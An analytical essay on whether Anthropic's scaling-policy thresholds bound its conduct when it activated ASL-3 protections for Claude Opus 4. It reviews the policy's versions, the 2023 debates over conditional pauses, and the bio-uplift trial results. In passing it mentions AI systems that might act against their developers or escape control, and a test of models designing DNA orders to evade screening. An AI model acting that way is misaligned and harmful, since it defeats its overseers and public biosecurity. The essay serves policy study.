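# Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 activation as a test of whether AI scaling thresholds bind

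## The policy, its safety levels and what it means for a threshold to bind

On 22 May 2025 the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable language model, under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. All its earlier models had shipped under ASL-2, the baseline. The added protections are meant only to stop users from getting the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the trained numbers that would let anyone run it without Anthropic's safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

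In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4's capabilities required ASL-3. When it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged that ASL-2 was enough but warned that models in the near future might need more. For Claude Opus 4, it decided before release to apply ASL-3, ruled out the need for any higher level, and kept the option of removing or adjusting the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

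A safety threshold in Anthropic's own policy had led to stronger protections, while training and release both went ahead. Whether the threshold changed what Anthropic did is harder to determine, and depends on how the policy works and what it means for a rule to "bind".

### What a scaling policy is

A scaling policy is a developer's published account of the protections it will put in place as its models grow more capable. "Scaling" means training models with ever more computing power, which tends to make them more capable in ways their developers cannot fully predict. Anthropic became the first company to publish such a policy when it issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, in the spirit of a framework from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports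 that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026 and that these company frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The RSP is a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026), not a law. Anthropic wrote it, one of the company's own officers decides how to interpret it, and its board can change it.

### Thresholds and the two standards

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, and governed it. Its core is a promise that Anthropic will strengthen its protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance. Each threshold has a set of required safeguards that determine how much stronger the protections must be.

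Each safety level has a deployment standard, which guards against misuse of a working model by customers or Anthropic's own staff, and a security standard, which guards against theft of the weights. Neither standard can replace the other, because a filter on Anthropic's servers has no effect on a stolen copy running elsewhere, and securing the weights doesn't stop a customer from tricking the model into answering. A level describes how strongly a model is protected, not how dangerous it is, so a model can be at ASL-3 without anyone having shown that it has the capability ASL-3 guards against.

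The levels differ mainly in which attackers their security is meant to stop. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 security should stop criminal hacking groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but it is not required to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail, would have to protect against states.

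Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets four thresholds, two for weapons and two for the automation of AI research:

| Threshold | Capability | Deployment side | Security side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improving the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 (expected) | ASL-4 (expected) |
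| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | No set level; a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in the efficiency of training methods | No set level; a similar written case (expected) | At least ASL-4 |

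CBRN-3 was the threshold at issue in May 2025, and it is the only one of the four that requires exactly the set of safeguards Anthropic activated. Version 2.2 of the policy lists cyberattack capabilities as something to keep assessing but sets no threshold for them, so a model's hacking ability could not trigger ASL-3, however strong it became.

To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, Anthropic first runs a quick check of whether it is notably more capable than the last model tested in full. A new model counts as notably more capable if it performs, in the relevant fields, as the earlier one would if trained with at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, may also order full testing at their discretion.

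Anthropic must then use full testing to argue that the model is safely below the threshold. It must show that it has identified the likely routes to catastrophe, that its tests give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and that researchers with an attacker's resources cannot get much useful output from a version without the safety training. It must also forecast how the results might change before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument succeeds.

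If Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it must act as though the model had. This rule-out standard is unusual because it requires no proof that the model can help an amateur build a weapon. In a footnote to version 2.2, the company anticipates that this could lead to a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

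Anthropic must then bring the model up to ASL-3 and test again to confirm that it does not need ASL-4. If the ASL-3 protections are not ready, the policy provides for interim measures or, failing those, a stop until the protections are ready.

It is unclear whether the policy required Anthropic to activate ASL-3 on 22 May or Anthropic chose to do so. The announcement restates the rule that Anthropic must step up its protections if it has not yet determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. It later calls the decision proactive and cites Anthropic's freedom under the policy to apply a higher standard than it is sure it needs. If Anthropic had tried and failed to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, ASL-3 was compulsory, but if it acted before completing the assessment, the rule did not yet require the move. The protections are the same in both cases, but if Anthropic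 acted before the rule compelled it to, it might have done so without the rule.

### The versions

The policy has changed often, and an argument about one version may not hold for another. Anthropic keeps a dated list on its website, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) brings it up to July 2026. The effective dates are:

- 1.0: 19 September 2023
- 2.0: 15 October 2024
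- 2.1: 31 March 2025
- 2.2: 14 May 2025
- 3.0: 24 February 2026
- 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3: 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026
- 3.4: 8 July 2026

Version 3.4 still appears to have been in force in mid-November 2026. In a newsletter article of 12 November, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) linked to it as the current policy and found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than an August risk report.

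Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and dropped the earlier commitment to pause. The ASL-3 protections remained, and under version 3.4 Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. This wording is close to the old CBRN-3 wording but omits radiological and nuclear weapons.

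### What it means for a rule to bind

Economists call a constraint binding when removing it would change what somebody does. Suppose a person chooses a quantity *x* to maximize a payoff *f(x)*, but *x* may not exceed a limit *c*. The payoff rises smoothly to a single peak at *x\** and then falls. If *x\** is at or below *c*, the person chooses *x\** with or without the limit. If *x\** is above *c*, the person chooses *c* and would gain from any loosening of the limit. The gain per unit of loosening, *f′(c)*, is the limit's shadow price. A limit that does not bind has a shadow price of zero, even if it is written strictly and the person always obeys it.

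Following a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule binds. For example, a delivery firm might have a winter rule that no van may leave without snow chains if the forecast cannot rule out ice on the mountain road. One evening the forecast is unclear, so the rule applies to every van.

The rule applies to Anna, Ben and Carla, and all three comply without ever learning whether there was any ice. Anna keeps chains in her van from November to March, so she would have had them with her anyway. Ben would have left without chains, but because of the rule he fetches a set from the storeroom while his colleagues load the van, and he leaves at his usual time. Carla's depot has run out of chains, so she waits until noon the next day for a delivery before she leaves.

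In a scaling policy, a threshold *triggers* when the developer applies the protections attached to it, whether or not anyone has proved the capability. That happened to all three drivers. A threshold *binds on safeguards* when the rule makes the developer adopt protections that it would not otherwise have adopted, as it did with Ben and Carla. It *binds on pace* when the rule makes the developer delay or stop training or a release that would otherwise have gone ahead. Only Carla lost time, and hers was a conditional pause, which ends when the protections are in place.

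These definitions are harder to apply to an AI company than to the vans, partly because a rule may have its effect long before it triggers. If Ben's manager stocked the storeroom in October because of the winter rule, an observer at the gate in January sees no delay and little disruption, and may conclude that the rule did nothing. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards alongside version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, seven months before it released Claude Opus 4. Any binding effect on safeguards would have to appear largely in the preparation during those months. If that work also took engineers away from the model or pushed back a planned release, the rule caused a delay that outsiders would have had trouble seeing.

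A rule bound only if the company would have acted differently without it, and nobody can observe what it would have done. Anthropic had other reasons to protect its weights, which are commercially valuable, and to keep its product from being used in a weapons plot. Anthropic says the policy has succeeded as a "forcing function", a device that gets difficult work done by a deadline. The people who say so were there, so their account is some evidence, but they also have an interest in the answer. Better evidence would be burdens that the company had no commercial reason to accept, commitments recorded before the event, or a comparable developer that had no such rule and left out the same protections.

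The textbook constraint also comes from outside, as a budget or a statute does, whereas Anthropic wrote its own. A self-imposed rule can bind only if breaking or rewriting it harms the company in some way. Williams and Freund expect the harm to be mainly reputational. They argue that while the commitment to pause stood, releasing a model without adequate protections would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. Even so, they write that they already considered it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

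They also relay a worry that Anthropic raised when it rewrote the policy. Because crossing a threshold brings burdensome duties or even a halt, the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A rule with this flaw binds in the economist's sense, because it changes behaviour, but it does so by distorting the measurement, which makes nobody safer. The rule-out standard helps because a developer cannot escape its duties by leaving open whether a model has crossed the threshold. The protection is only partial, though, as long as the same company judges whether crossing has been ruled out.

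### The two claims

The first claim is that capability thresholds in company policies never trigger, because a developer that both sets and grades the test will always either find its model below the threshold or move the threshold. The second is that thresholds do trigger added safeguards but never a halt.

Under the definition above, the release of Claude Opus 4 is a counterexample that refutes the first claim. Someone who held that claim could still argue for a weaker version, that Anthropic would have added the protections anyway. That version concerns binding on safeguards, and the activation alone does not settle it.

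The second claim is harder to test. The release is consistent with it, since Anthropic applied the safeguards and did not stop, but a single release cannot establish a "never". The release also fits two different accounts of the stop clause. Anthropic may have been in Ben's position, with the protections ready in time and a rule that would otherwise have held it back. Or Anthropic may have been ready to waive the rule the first time the protections were not ready. Telling these apart takes evidence about how close the protections came to missing the release date, and about what Anthropic would have done if they had missed it.

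## What supporters and critics of scaling policies predicted before 2025

Most of the predictions date from a few weeks in the autumn of 2023, when Anthropic had just issued the first version of its policy and the British government was about to host a summit on AI safety. People who feared a catastrophe from AI were arguing over whether to back such company policies or demand a halt, mostly on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Few of them gave dates or odds for what they expected, so saying what each would have predicted for the first trigger usually takes some inference.

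### Pauses with conditions attached

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed scaling policies. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined such a policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling until those protections improve. METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would make a catastrophe much less likely than business as usual, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and called them a first step.

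Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right* that anyone calling for a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and could campaign for companies to write that condition into their scaling policies. He thought a call to pause without such a condition gave companies and governments nothing definite to adopt. One reader replied that "stop building bigger AIs" was definite enough. Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop, but considered it unrealistic for the time being.

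Hubinger described one way things might go well, but did not claim that it would happen by default. In this scenario, companies promise to stop scaling when a model reaches a set level on tests of dangerous capabilities, and to resume only once they have met stated targets for safety and security. Once this system is working, governments turn it into law. Later, when models might be capable of escaping human control, a company has to show that it understands what is happening inside its model. If it can't, it remains barred from scaling further and has to move people from scaling to work on understanding the model.

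He also explained that companies would sign because the strictest conditions apply only to future, more powerful models, and organisations give up possible future value more readily than value they already have. The same reasoning suggests that companies will find the conditions harder to accept as a threshold approaches. By then, the future model has become a finished product with customers waiting, and the company faces the kind of loss it would have refused at the start.

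In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately pause work on chips and algorithms as well as large training runs. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

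Most people did not share Karnofsky's views, so he worried that a campaign for a pause would produce only a partial one. For example, a temporary ban on large training runs might leave chips and algorithms improving, and progress would then be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He saw scaling policies as a compromise that people who thought the danger remote could also accept. He thought the most valuable step was for people to agree that developers must prepare for a pause, and that they could revise the conditions for it later.

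Both men ultimately wanted regulation. Karnofsky wrote that it was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. The supporters' predictions held up fairly well here, since the policies spread to other companies and into law, but that doesn't show whether any of them binds.

Among supporters, Paul Christiano, who had been refining and advocating for scaling policies, came closest to predicting whether they would bind. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduce risk by creating urgency around key protective measures and by raising the probability of a pause if a company can't put those measures in place quickly enough. The first effect constrains a company's safeguards, while the second constrains its pace. Only the first has to appear every time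 a threshold is triggered, because a company that has its protections ready in time does what Christiano hoped for without pausing.

### Critics who wanted a halt

On the eve of the summit, Nate Soares reviewed six companies' safety policies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He ranked Anthropic's policy first, closely followed by OpenAI's, but said he would give every company an F. He also called for an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

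His main complaint was that developers scaled up by default, and even the most conscientious offered only vague conditions for stopping. He would have much preferred a promise not to scale unless certain listed signs showed a real need to. Still, he welcomed companies naming conditions for a pause as a first step. He thought capability tests were at least harmless, and valuable mainly because they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary.

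Soares accepted that tests could trigger, and he asked governments to plan for it. The leading companies might then say that they could not proceed safely, while small research groups were not far behind them. He wrote that it was fine to hope the problems would be easy to fix, but he did not expect them to be.

Critics also attacked the supporters themselves. In an October 2023 essay, Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed only as Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They wrote that many of its members privately believed a saner world would stop all progress towards human-level AI, but were far louder in public about supporting scaling policies. As a result, the pair said, people kept telling them that they were in a minority and that experts had found an acceptable way to continue.

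A reader replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. The charge also fits Karnofsky poorly, since he published his wish for a pause and his support for scaling policies in the same post. The essay doesn't predict whether a threshold would ever trigger, but its argument suggests that if one did, companies and their allies would cite it as evidence that scaling can continue responsibly.

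Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2023), made a more technical objection in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that the framework lacked core components of basic risk management and let companies oversell while underdelivering, and he expected it to do harm by default. He thought nobody could rule out a 1% chance of human extinction from ASL-3 systems, so "catastrophic scaling" might be a more apt name. On that view, Anthropic could fully comply with its policy at the first threshold and still run a risk that no responsible body would accept.

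### Whether the policy named a real condition for stopping

The most useful argument for judging the activation was narrower and appeared in the comments on several of these posts. Akash Wasil accused supporters of a motte-and-bailey, meaning that they defended a modest claim when challenged and a more ambitious one the rest of the time. He wrote that a good policy would name its tests, the score at which scaling stops, and the score on some further test at which it may resume. He found the existing policies closer to a promise to improve security and work out the rest later.

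Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and argued that Anthropic's policy set no real condition for stopping. One reader had summarised version 1.0 as saying that if a model set off the ASL-3 tests during training, Anthropic had to stop until it had made the weights unlikely to be stolen by non-state groups and expensive for states to steal, and had published a definition of ASL-4. Habryka agreed that the security work was costly, but replied that Anthropic already planned to do it and could do it whenever it liked. He took a pause to mean that the company wanted to go on scaling but was unable to, and he could not imagine that happening under the policy.

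Hubinger called this plainly false. He replied that the security conditions could force a pause on their own, and that Anthropic had promised to write further conditions by the time it reached ASL-3. He thought the conditions for pausing were very clear, but said that they and their safeguards were not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Another defender gave a better answer, which was that these policies are designed as conditional pauses. A company that meets the standard in time never has to pause, so it has a reason to start the work early. Habryka's point was that Anthropic would always conclude that it had met the standard.

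Supporters and critics made nearly the same prediction about the first time a model triggered a scaling threshold. They expected the developer to add new protections and release the model on schedule. They disagreed about whether that would be a success, so an activation without a delay can't show which side was right.

A prediction market gave a 35% chance that Anthropic would pause for at least a month because of its security commitments, and one critic wrote that this had moved him somewhat towards thinking the commitments were concrete. A single market price is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people with a stake in the answer took the commitments seriously.

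Readers also disagreed about what would stop. Anthropic had promised to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment when its protections fell behind. One reader pointed out that the literal wording let the company keep this promise by delaying a release while it went on training larger models. A defender replied that the policy had separate conditions for training and for deployment. Either a delayed release or a halted training run would count as binding on pace, but only a halted run would give the critics much of what they wanted.

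### The unwritten level above

In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka and Greenblatt (2023) discussed whether such a document is meant to describe what a company expects to do or to bind the company to do it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, was more hopeful about the policies than Habryka, who thought that the two purposes conflict. Habryka argued that a company that can't take back what it publishes will avoid committing to anything real. He believed this was why Anthropic had only promised to make the most important decisions, those about ASL-4, later.

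He suggested the name "Conditional Pause Commitments" for a plainer document in which companies say when they would stop and resume. Greenblatt agreed that this was a better term and thought it basically described what scaling policies were meant to be, though he regretted that it didn't mention the protections. He also thought written policies had a use that had little to do with stopping, since they make it easier for employees to object or blow the whistle.

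Greenblatt also gave about 60% to Anthropic producing ASL-4 tests and some specific protections within two years, provided that ASL-3 had not triggered by then. Habryka roughly agreed. ASL-3 triggered before the two years were up, so the estimate was never tested. They had also asked whether Anthropic would do this work before ASL-3 triggered, but did not settle on a separate figure. By May 2025 Anthropic had done part of it. Its policy named the relevant capabilities, but the protections were unfinished.

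Neither man considered ASL-3 the main danger. Greenblatt said he was not very worried about misuse at that level, and both were chiefly concerned with AI systems that might act against their developers. The activation therefore tests the scaling policy on a risk that these critics considered the easier of the two.

### Three versions of the sceptical claim

Habryka's objection could hold even if a threshold triggered and the company followed its rule honestly. A more cynical view is that the company will make sure the rule never constrains it. It might do this in three ways, each leaving different evidence.

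**Setting the threshold too high.** If no model can reach the threshold, the company never has to act. No prominent critic seems to have argued in 2023 or 2024 that the threshold was strictly unreachable. Soares was planning for triggers, Wasil objected to vagueness, and Habryka objected to what would happen after the trigger. In 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, claimed that he had been right to call Anthropic's policy empty. His remark appears in the post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and a reader of the post asked where he had said so in advance. Even if he had, "empty" could describe any of the three methods.

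Hubinger, a supporter, came closest to predicting that the thresholds would never be triggered. He listed as an advantage that the policy will never restrict language models if they never reach the dangerous levels. But he was talking about progress stalling, and he did not suggest that anyone would set the thresholds too high to reach. The strict claim that they would never be triggered seems to be more a shorthand for general distrust than a position somebody argued for, so the activation refutes it without doing much to weaken the sceptics' case.

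**Adjusting the tests.** A company could set a threshold within reach but run or interpret its tests so that the model falls short. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay explained this suspicion without fully sharing it. Amazon had just promised Anthropic $4 billion, which the commenter saw as a strong incentive to skew the results and announce that the model was not yet at ASL-3.

Even honest tests can miss some of what a model can do. Hubinger had claimed that careful engineers can reliably measure a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it. A critic objected that people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, and that a model may do far more with tools and other software than on its own. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated the claim, but he still thought the problem was manageable. He wanted companies to commit to something like an external auditor, as evidence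 that they would not hold back in their own tests.

Habryka and Greenblatt distinguished between using a test to warn that a model may be dangerous and using one to certify that a company may proceed. Greenblatt thought that reasonably good warning tests were possible for both ASL-3 and ASL-4, but he agreed that certification was very tricky. Habryka expected no such benchmark to withstand billions or trillions of dollars of economic pressure. Greenblatt did not claim that his warning tests would withstand a determined effort to make a capable model look weak. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of METR's proposal, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, wanted a threshold that nobody could game and that would bring AI development to a nearly complete stop, and did not see how the proposed policies helped with that.

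Other critics worried more about the burden of proof. They feared that governments would copy the policies into law and let companies scale until an auditor could show clear signs of danger. The rule-out standard in force in May 2025 partly addressed this concern, but it put the burden of proof on the company only when deciding whether to add protections. Once those were in place, Anthropic did not have to prove that further scaling was safe.

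If Anthropic were going to skew its test results, the obvious time was when they were unclear and the protections were expensive. It added the protections anyway, while the question was still open. That is good evidence that this threshold was binding at the time, but weaker evidence about a threshold that would require more expensive protections.

The prediction that companies would rewrite their policies was stated most plainly just after the activation, in a comment on a May 2025 post by Greenblatt. The post was about a change that Anthropic had made to its security requirements days before the release. The commenter wrote that they had long assumed such policies were toothless. They expected that if a policy conflicted with a company's wish to release a model, the company would either quickly revise the policy or revise the tests so that they did not trigger. The commenter thought the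 change seemed to confirm this. An assumption reported after the event deserves less credit than one written down beforehand, but parts of the argument were recorded in 2023.

Wasil had pointed out then that both METR and Anthropic expressly allowed a company to break its commitments if it feared losing the race to a less careful competitor, and he thought they were right to admit it. A supporter of that year's open letter for a six-month pause added that a company which pauses "until" it believes things are safe still faces the competitive pressure that drives scaling. That pressure discourages the company from pausing and, if it does pause, pushes it to resume as soon as possible.

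Another critic argued that a company could leave the higher levels undefined until it got close to them, then choose the strongest standard it knew it could meet rather than one sufficient for safety. It could do this without ever rewriting its policy. Hubinger replied that nobody yet knew how to write good tests for the higher levels, and that anything written in 2023 would be easy to game. Both points seem right to careful readers of the policy, and together they mean that outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company improved a standard as it learned more or fitted it to what it could already meet.

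Supporters answered that a company harms itself by going back on a published promise. One of them, writing on the newsletter site of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, argued that a company that drops its commitments looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own staff. It may also be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the promises to sell a product, and for misleading shareholders if it is publicly traded. The same writer added that large organisations find it hard to dismantle established teams and procedures.

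These drawbacks are real, but most of them depend on outsiders noticing the change and objecting to it. Narrowing a definition in a security standard attracts much less attention than scrapping a commitment to pause, and the company may have a respectable technical reason for it. So a sceptic who thinks the company will rewrite its policy should expect small, defensible amendments at the first trigger, and a large rewrite only when the policy threatens to do the company serious harm.

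Some supporters later moved closer to the sceptics. Looking back on the dialogue, Greenblatt wished he had said that AI companies probably won't pause on their own, and that the hope for voluntary policies was that they would build consensus or motivate work on protections. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, stressed that the company had always been able to revise its commitments. The post also said Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

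The positions make these predictions for a first trigger:

| Position | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | The company has the protections ready, or stops until it does | It goes ahead without them |
| Threshold too high | Nothing, because no model reaches the threshold | Any trigger |
| Adjusted tests | The company declares its model below the threshold | It adds protections while the test results leave the question open |
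| Rewritten policy | The company loosens whichever requirement stands in the way of the release | It meets the requirement as written, or delays the release |
| Checklist with no real stop | The company adds protections and loses no time | A delay that the company did not want |
| Case for a halt | Scaling continues, and companies cite the trigger as reassurance | A company or government halts scaling because of the trigger |

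## How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and decided

Testing is where a company can most easily avoid its own threshold. Anthropic chose the tests for Claude Opus 4, ran many of them, hired outside experts for others, and judged the results, which were mixed. In the trial that came closest to measuring what the threshold describes, the model stayed within the limit Anthropic had set, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway.

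### From the first check to the decision

The quick check compares a new model with the last one Anthropic tested in full, which may not be the last one it released. Small upgrades therefore add up until they reach the limit of four times the effective compute or six months of improvements. Anthropic counts the six months by the calendar because it has no measure of how much those improvements add. It reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4, that the model met neither criterion, so the policy required no new tests, though Anthropic ran some automated ones voluntarily.

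Claude Opus 4 went through full testing, which Anthropic aims to finish within about a month. Anthropic assesses whether the model is unlikely to reach a threshold even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. It allows for these improvements because someone might steal the model and spend months making it more capable.

The policy requires Anthropic to make a case on four points: the routes to catastrophe, the test results, what an attacker could get out of the model, and a forecast. Anthropic can fail on any of them even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous. On the first, besides covering the routes it tested, it must argue that no untested route carries a substantial risk. On the second, it must check that a low score reflects the model and not a badly designed test. A poor test counts against the company because such a test can't provide strong evidence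 that a skill is missing. On the third, its researchers must try the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting within a realistic attacker's means. The forecast can be informal.

The first version of the policy relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. Version 2.0 replaced them with this argued case. Anthropic said that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In 2023, Wasil had asked for named tests and a score at which scaling stops. An argued case can include evidence that nobody foresaw, but outsiders have no single score to hold the company to.

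Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote a capability report on Claude Opus 4. Another Anthropic team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised it. The testers had tried many snapshots of the model from different points in its training. According to the company's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models, the report included the highest scores that any snapshot achieved. This method is cautious because it can credit a model with a mix of strengths that no single snapshot had.

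The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received the report and the criticism, and made the decision. Before a release, they must share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy. The policy does not require either body to approve the decision.

If the showing succeeds, the model stays at ASL-2. If it succeeds only narrowly, the officer may limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until ASL-3 is ready. If it fails, the model counts as having crossed the threshold. The policy has no separate outcome for a model whose status remains unclear.

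### What the tests were supposed to measure

CBRN-3 concerns what attackers could do with the model compared with what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The imagined attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic admits this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also keeps a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections.

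The policy defines the threshold in two slightly different ways. The short definition refers to helping people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. The detailed definition in an appendix, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) repeats, refers to helping people obtain, produce *or* deploy them. A model that helps a great deal with the early steps but fails at the later ones could meet only the detailed definition.

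Nearly all the published evidence is about biology, so outsiders can examine the case for only one of the four kinds of weapon at issue. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes for AI safety. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives the company only high-level results that Anthropic does not publish.

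Anthropic uses two kinds of tests. A rule-out test is one that a dangerous model should pass, so failing it suggests that the model lacks the dangerous capability, but passing it shows little. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it indicates the capability. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need human participants and are much harder to run. A model can pass enough rule-out tests that Anthropic can no longer rule out the capability, long before anyone has good evidence that the model would help a real attacker.

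### The planning trials

In the most direct test, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some without. The control group used only basic internet resources, because Anthropic wants to measure a model's usefulness against the most accessible alternative. Few other companies seem to have run a similar trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six. A developer that runs no trial has fewer results that could raise concern, though under a rule-out standard it would also have less evidence to clear its model.

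Anthropic had run two of these trials on Claude Sonnet 3.7, one with its own employees and one with outsiders from the contractor Sepal. Participants had 12 hours spread over two days, and those with Claude used a version without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the outsiders averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while the employees averaged 27% and 57%. One employee with Claude reached 91%, but every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

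Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capability, and that a score below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. It also judged the results by *uplift*, the average score with the model divided by the average without it. Its threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 5 or more in a realistic trial would mean significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Sonnet 3.7's uplift was about 2.1.

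For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 outside participants, who again had up to two days. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. All the participants made critical errors. Anthropic gives the uplift as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Opus 4's uplift was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

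Simple arithmetic supports that caution. Anthropic reports the averages as 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group. If *m₀* and *m₁* are the two averages and *s₀* and *s₁* are their standard errors, the relative error of the ratio *m₁/m₀* is roughly

√[(*s₀/m₀*)² + (*s₁/m₁*)²].

If the ± figures are standard errors, the range within one standard error of 2.53 is about 1.1 to 3.9. If they instead describe the spread among individual participants, with about nine people in each group, the range is about 2.1 to 3.0. Both ranges include the 2.8 limit. For Sonnet 4, whose group averaged 42% ± 11%, the same calculations give about 0.7 to 2.7 and about 1.4 to 2.0, both below the limit. These are rough estimates from small groups, but they are consistent with Anthropic's different treatment of the two models.

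By contrast, the trial could not have reached the upper line, the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from Opus 4's group would have produced only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also had an alternative threshold, a raw score of 0.8, which seems to correspond to the 80% average it had set for Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4's group scored well below that.

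The grading also changed between the two rounds. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, Sonnet 3.7's uplift fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. If Opus 4's score differed between the rubrics by the same ratio, it would be about 3.5 under the older one, above the acceptable limit. Nobody reported regrading Opus 4 this way, and the two rubrics may not differ by a constant factor. A sceptic who expected Anthropic to adjust its tests would look for this kind of change, but Anthropic did not use the score from the newer rubric to clear the model, although it could have.

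A written plan is also a poor proxy for an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that the trials leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. To be conservative, it applied limits derived from realistic attacks to these written plans. It also wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates depended on a probabilistic model.

### Experts and automated tests

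Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning each model about weapons development, using versions with and without safety training. They had concluded that Sonnet 3.7 did not warrant ASL-3. For Opus 4, they noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, although the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

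The automated tests with the clearest thresholds were two long virology tasks, in which a model with tools had to complete realistic multi-step processes. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% would rule it in, and anything in between would call for more evaluation. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one task, with a best result of 83% out of five attempts, and scored 72% on the other.

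Anthropic did not treat this one score as decisive, and the results of other tests partly support that choice. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with a threshold of 27 and Sonnet 3.7's score of 18. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because of the human grading. In a separate test, models had to design DNA orders that would evade a supplier's safety screening and still work, and none completed the whole task.

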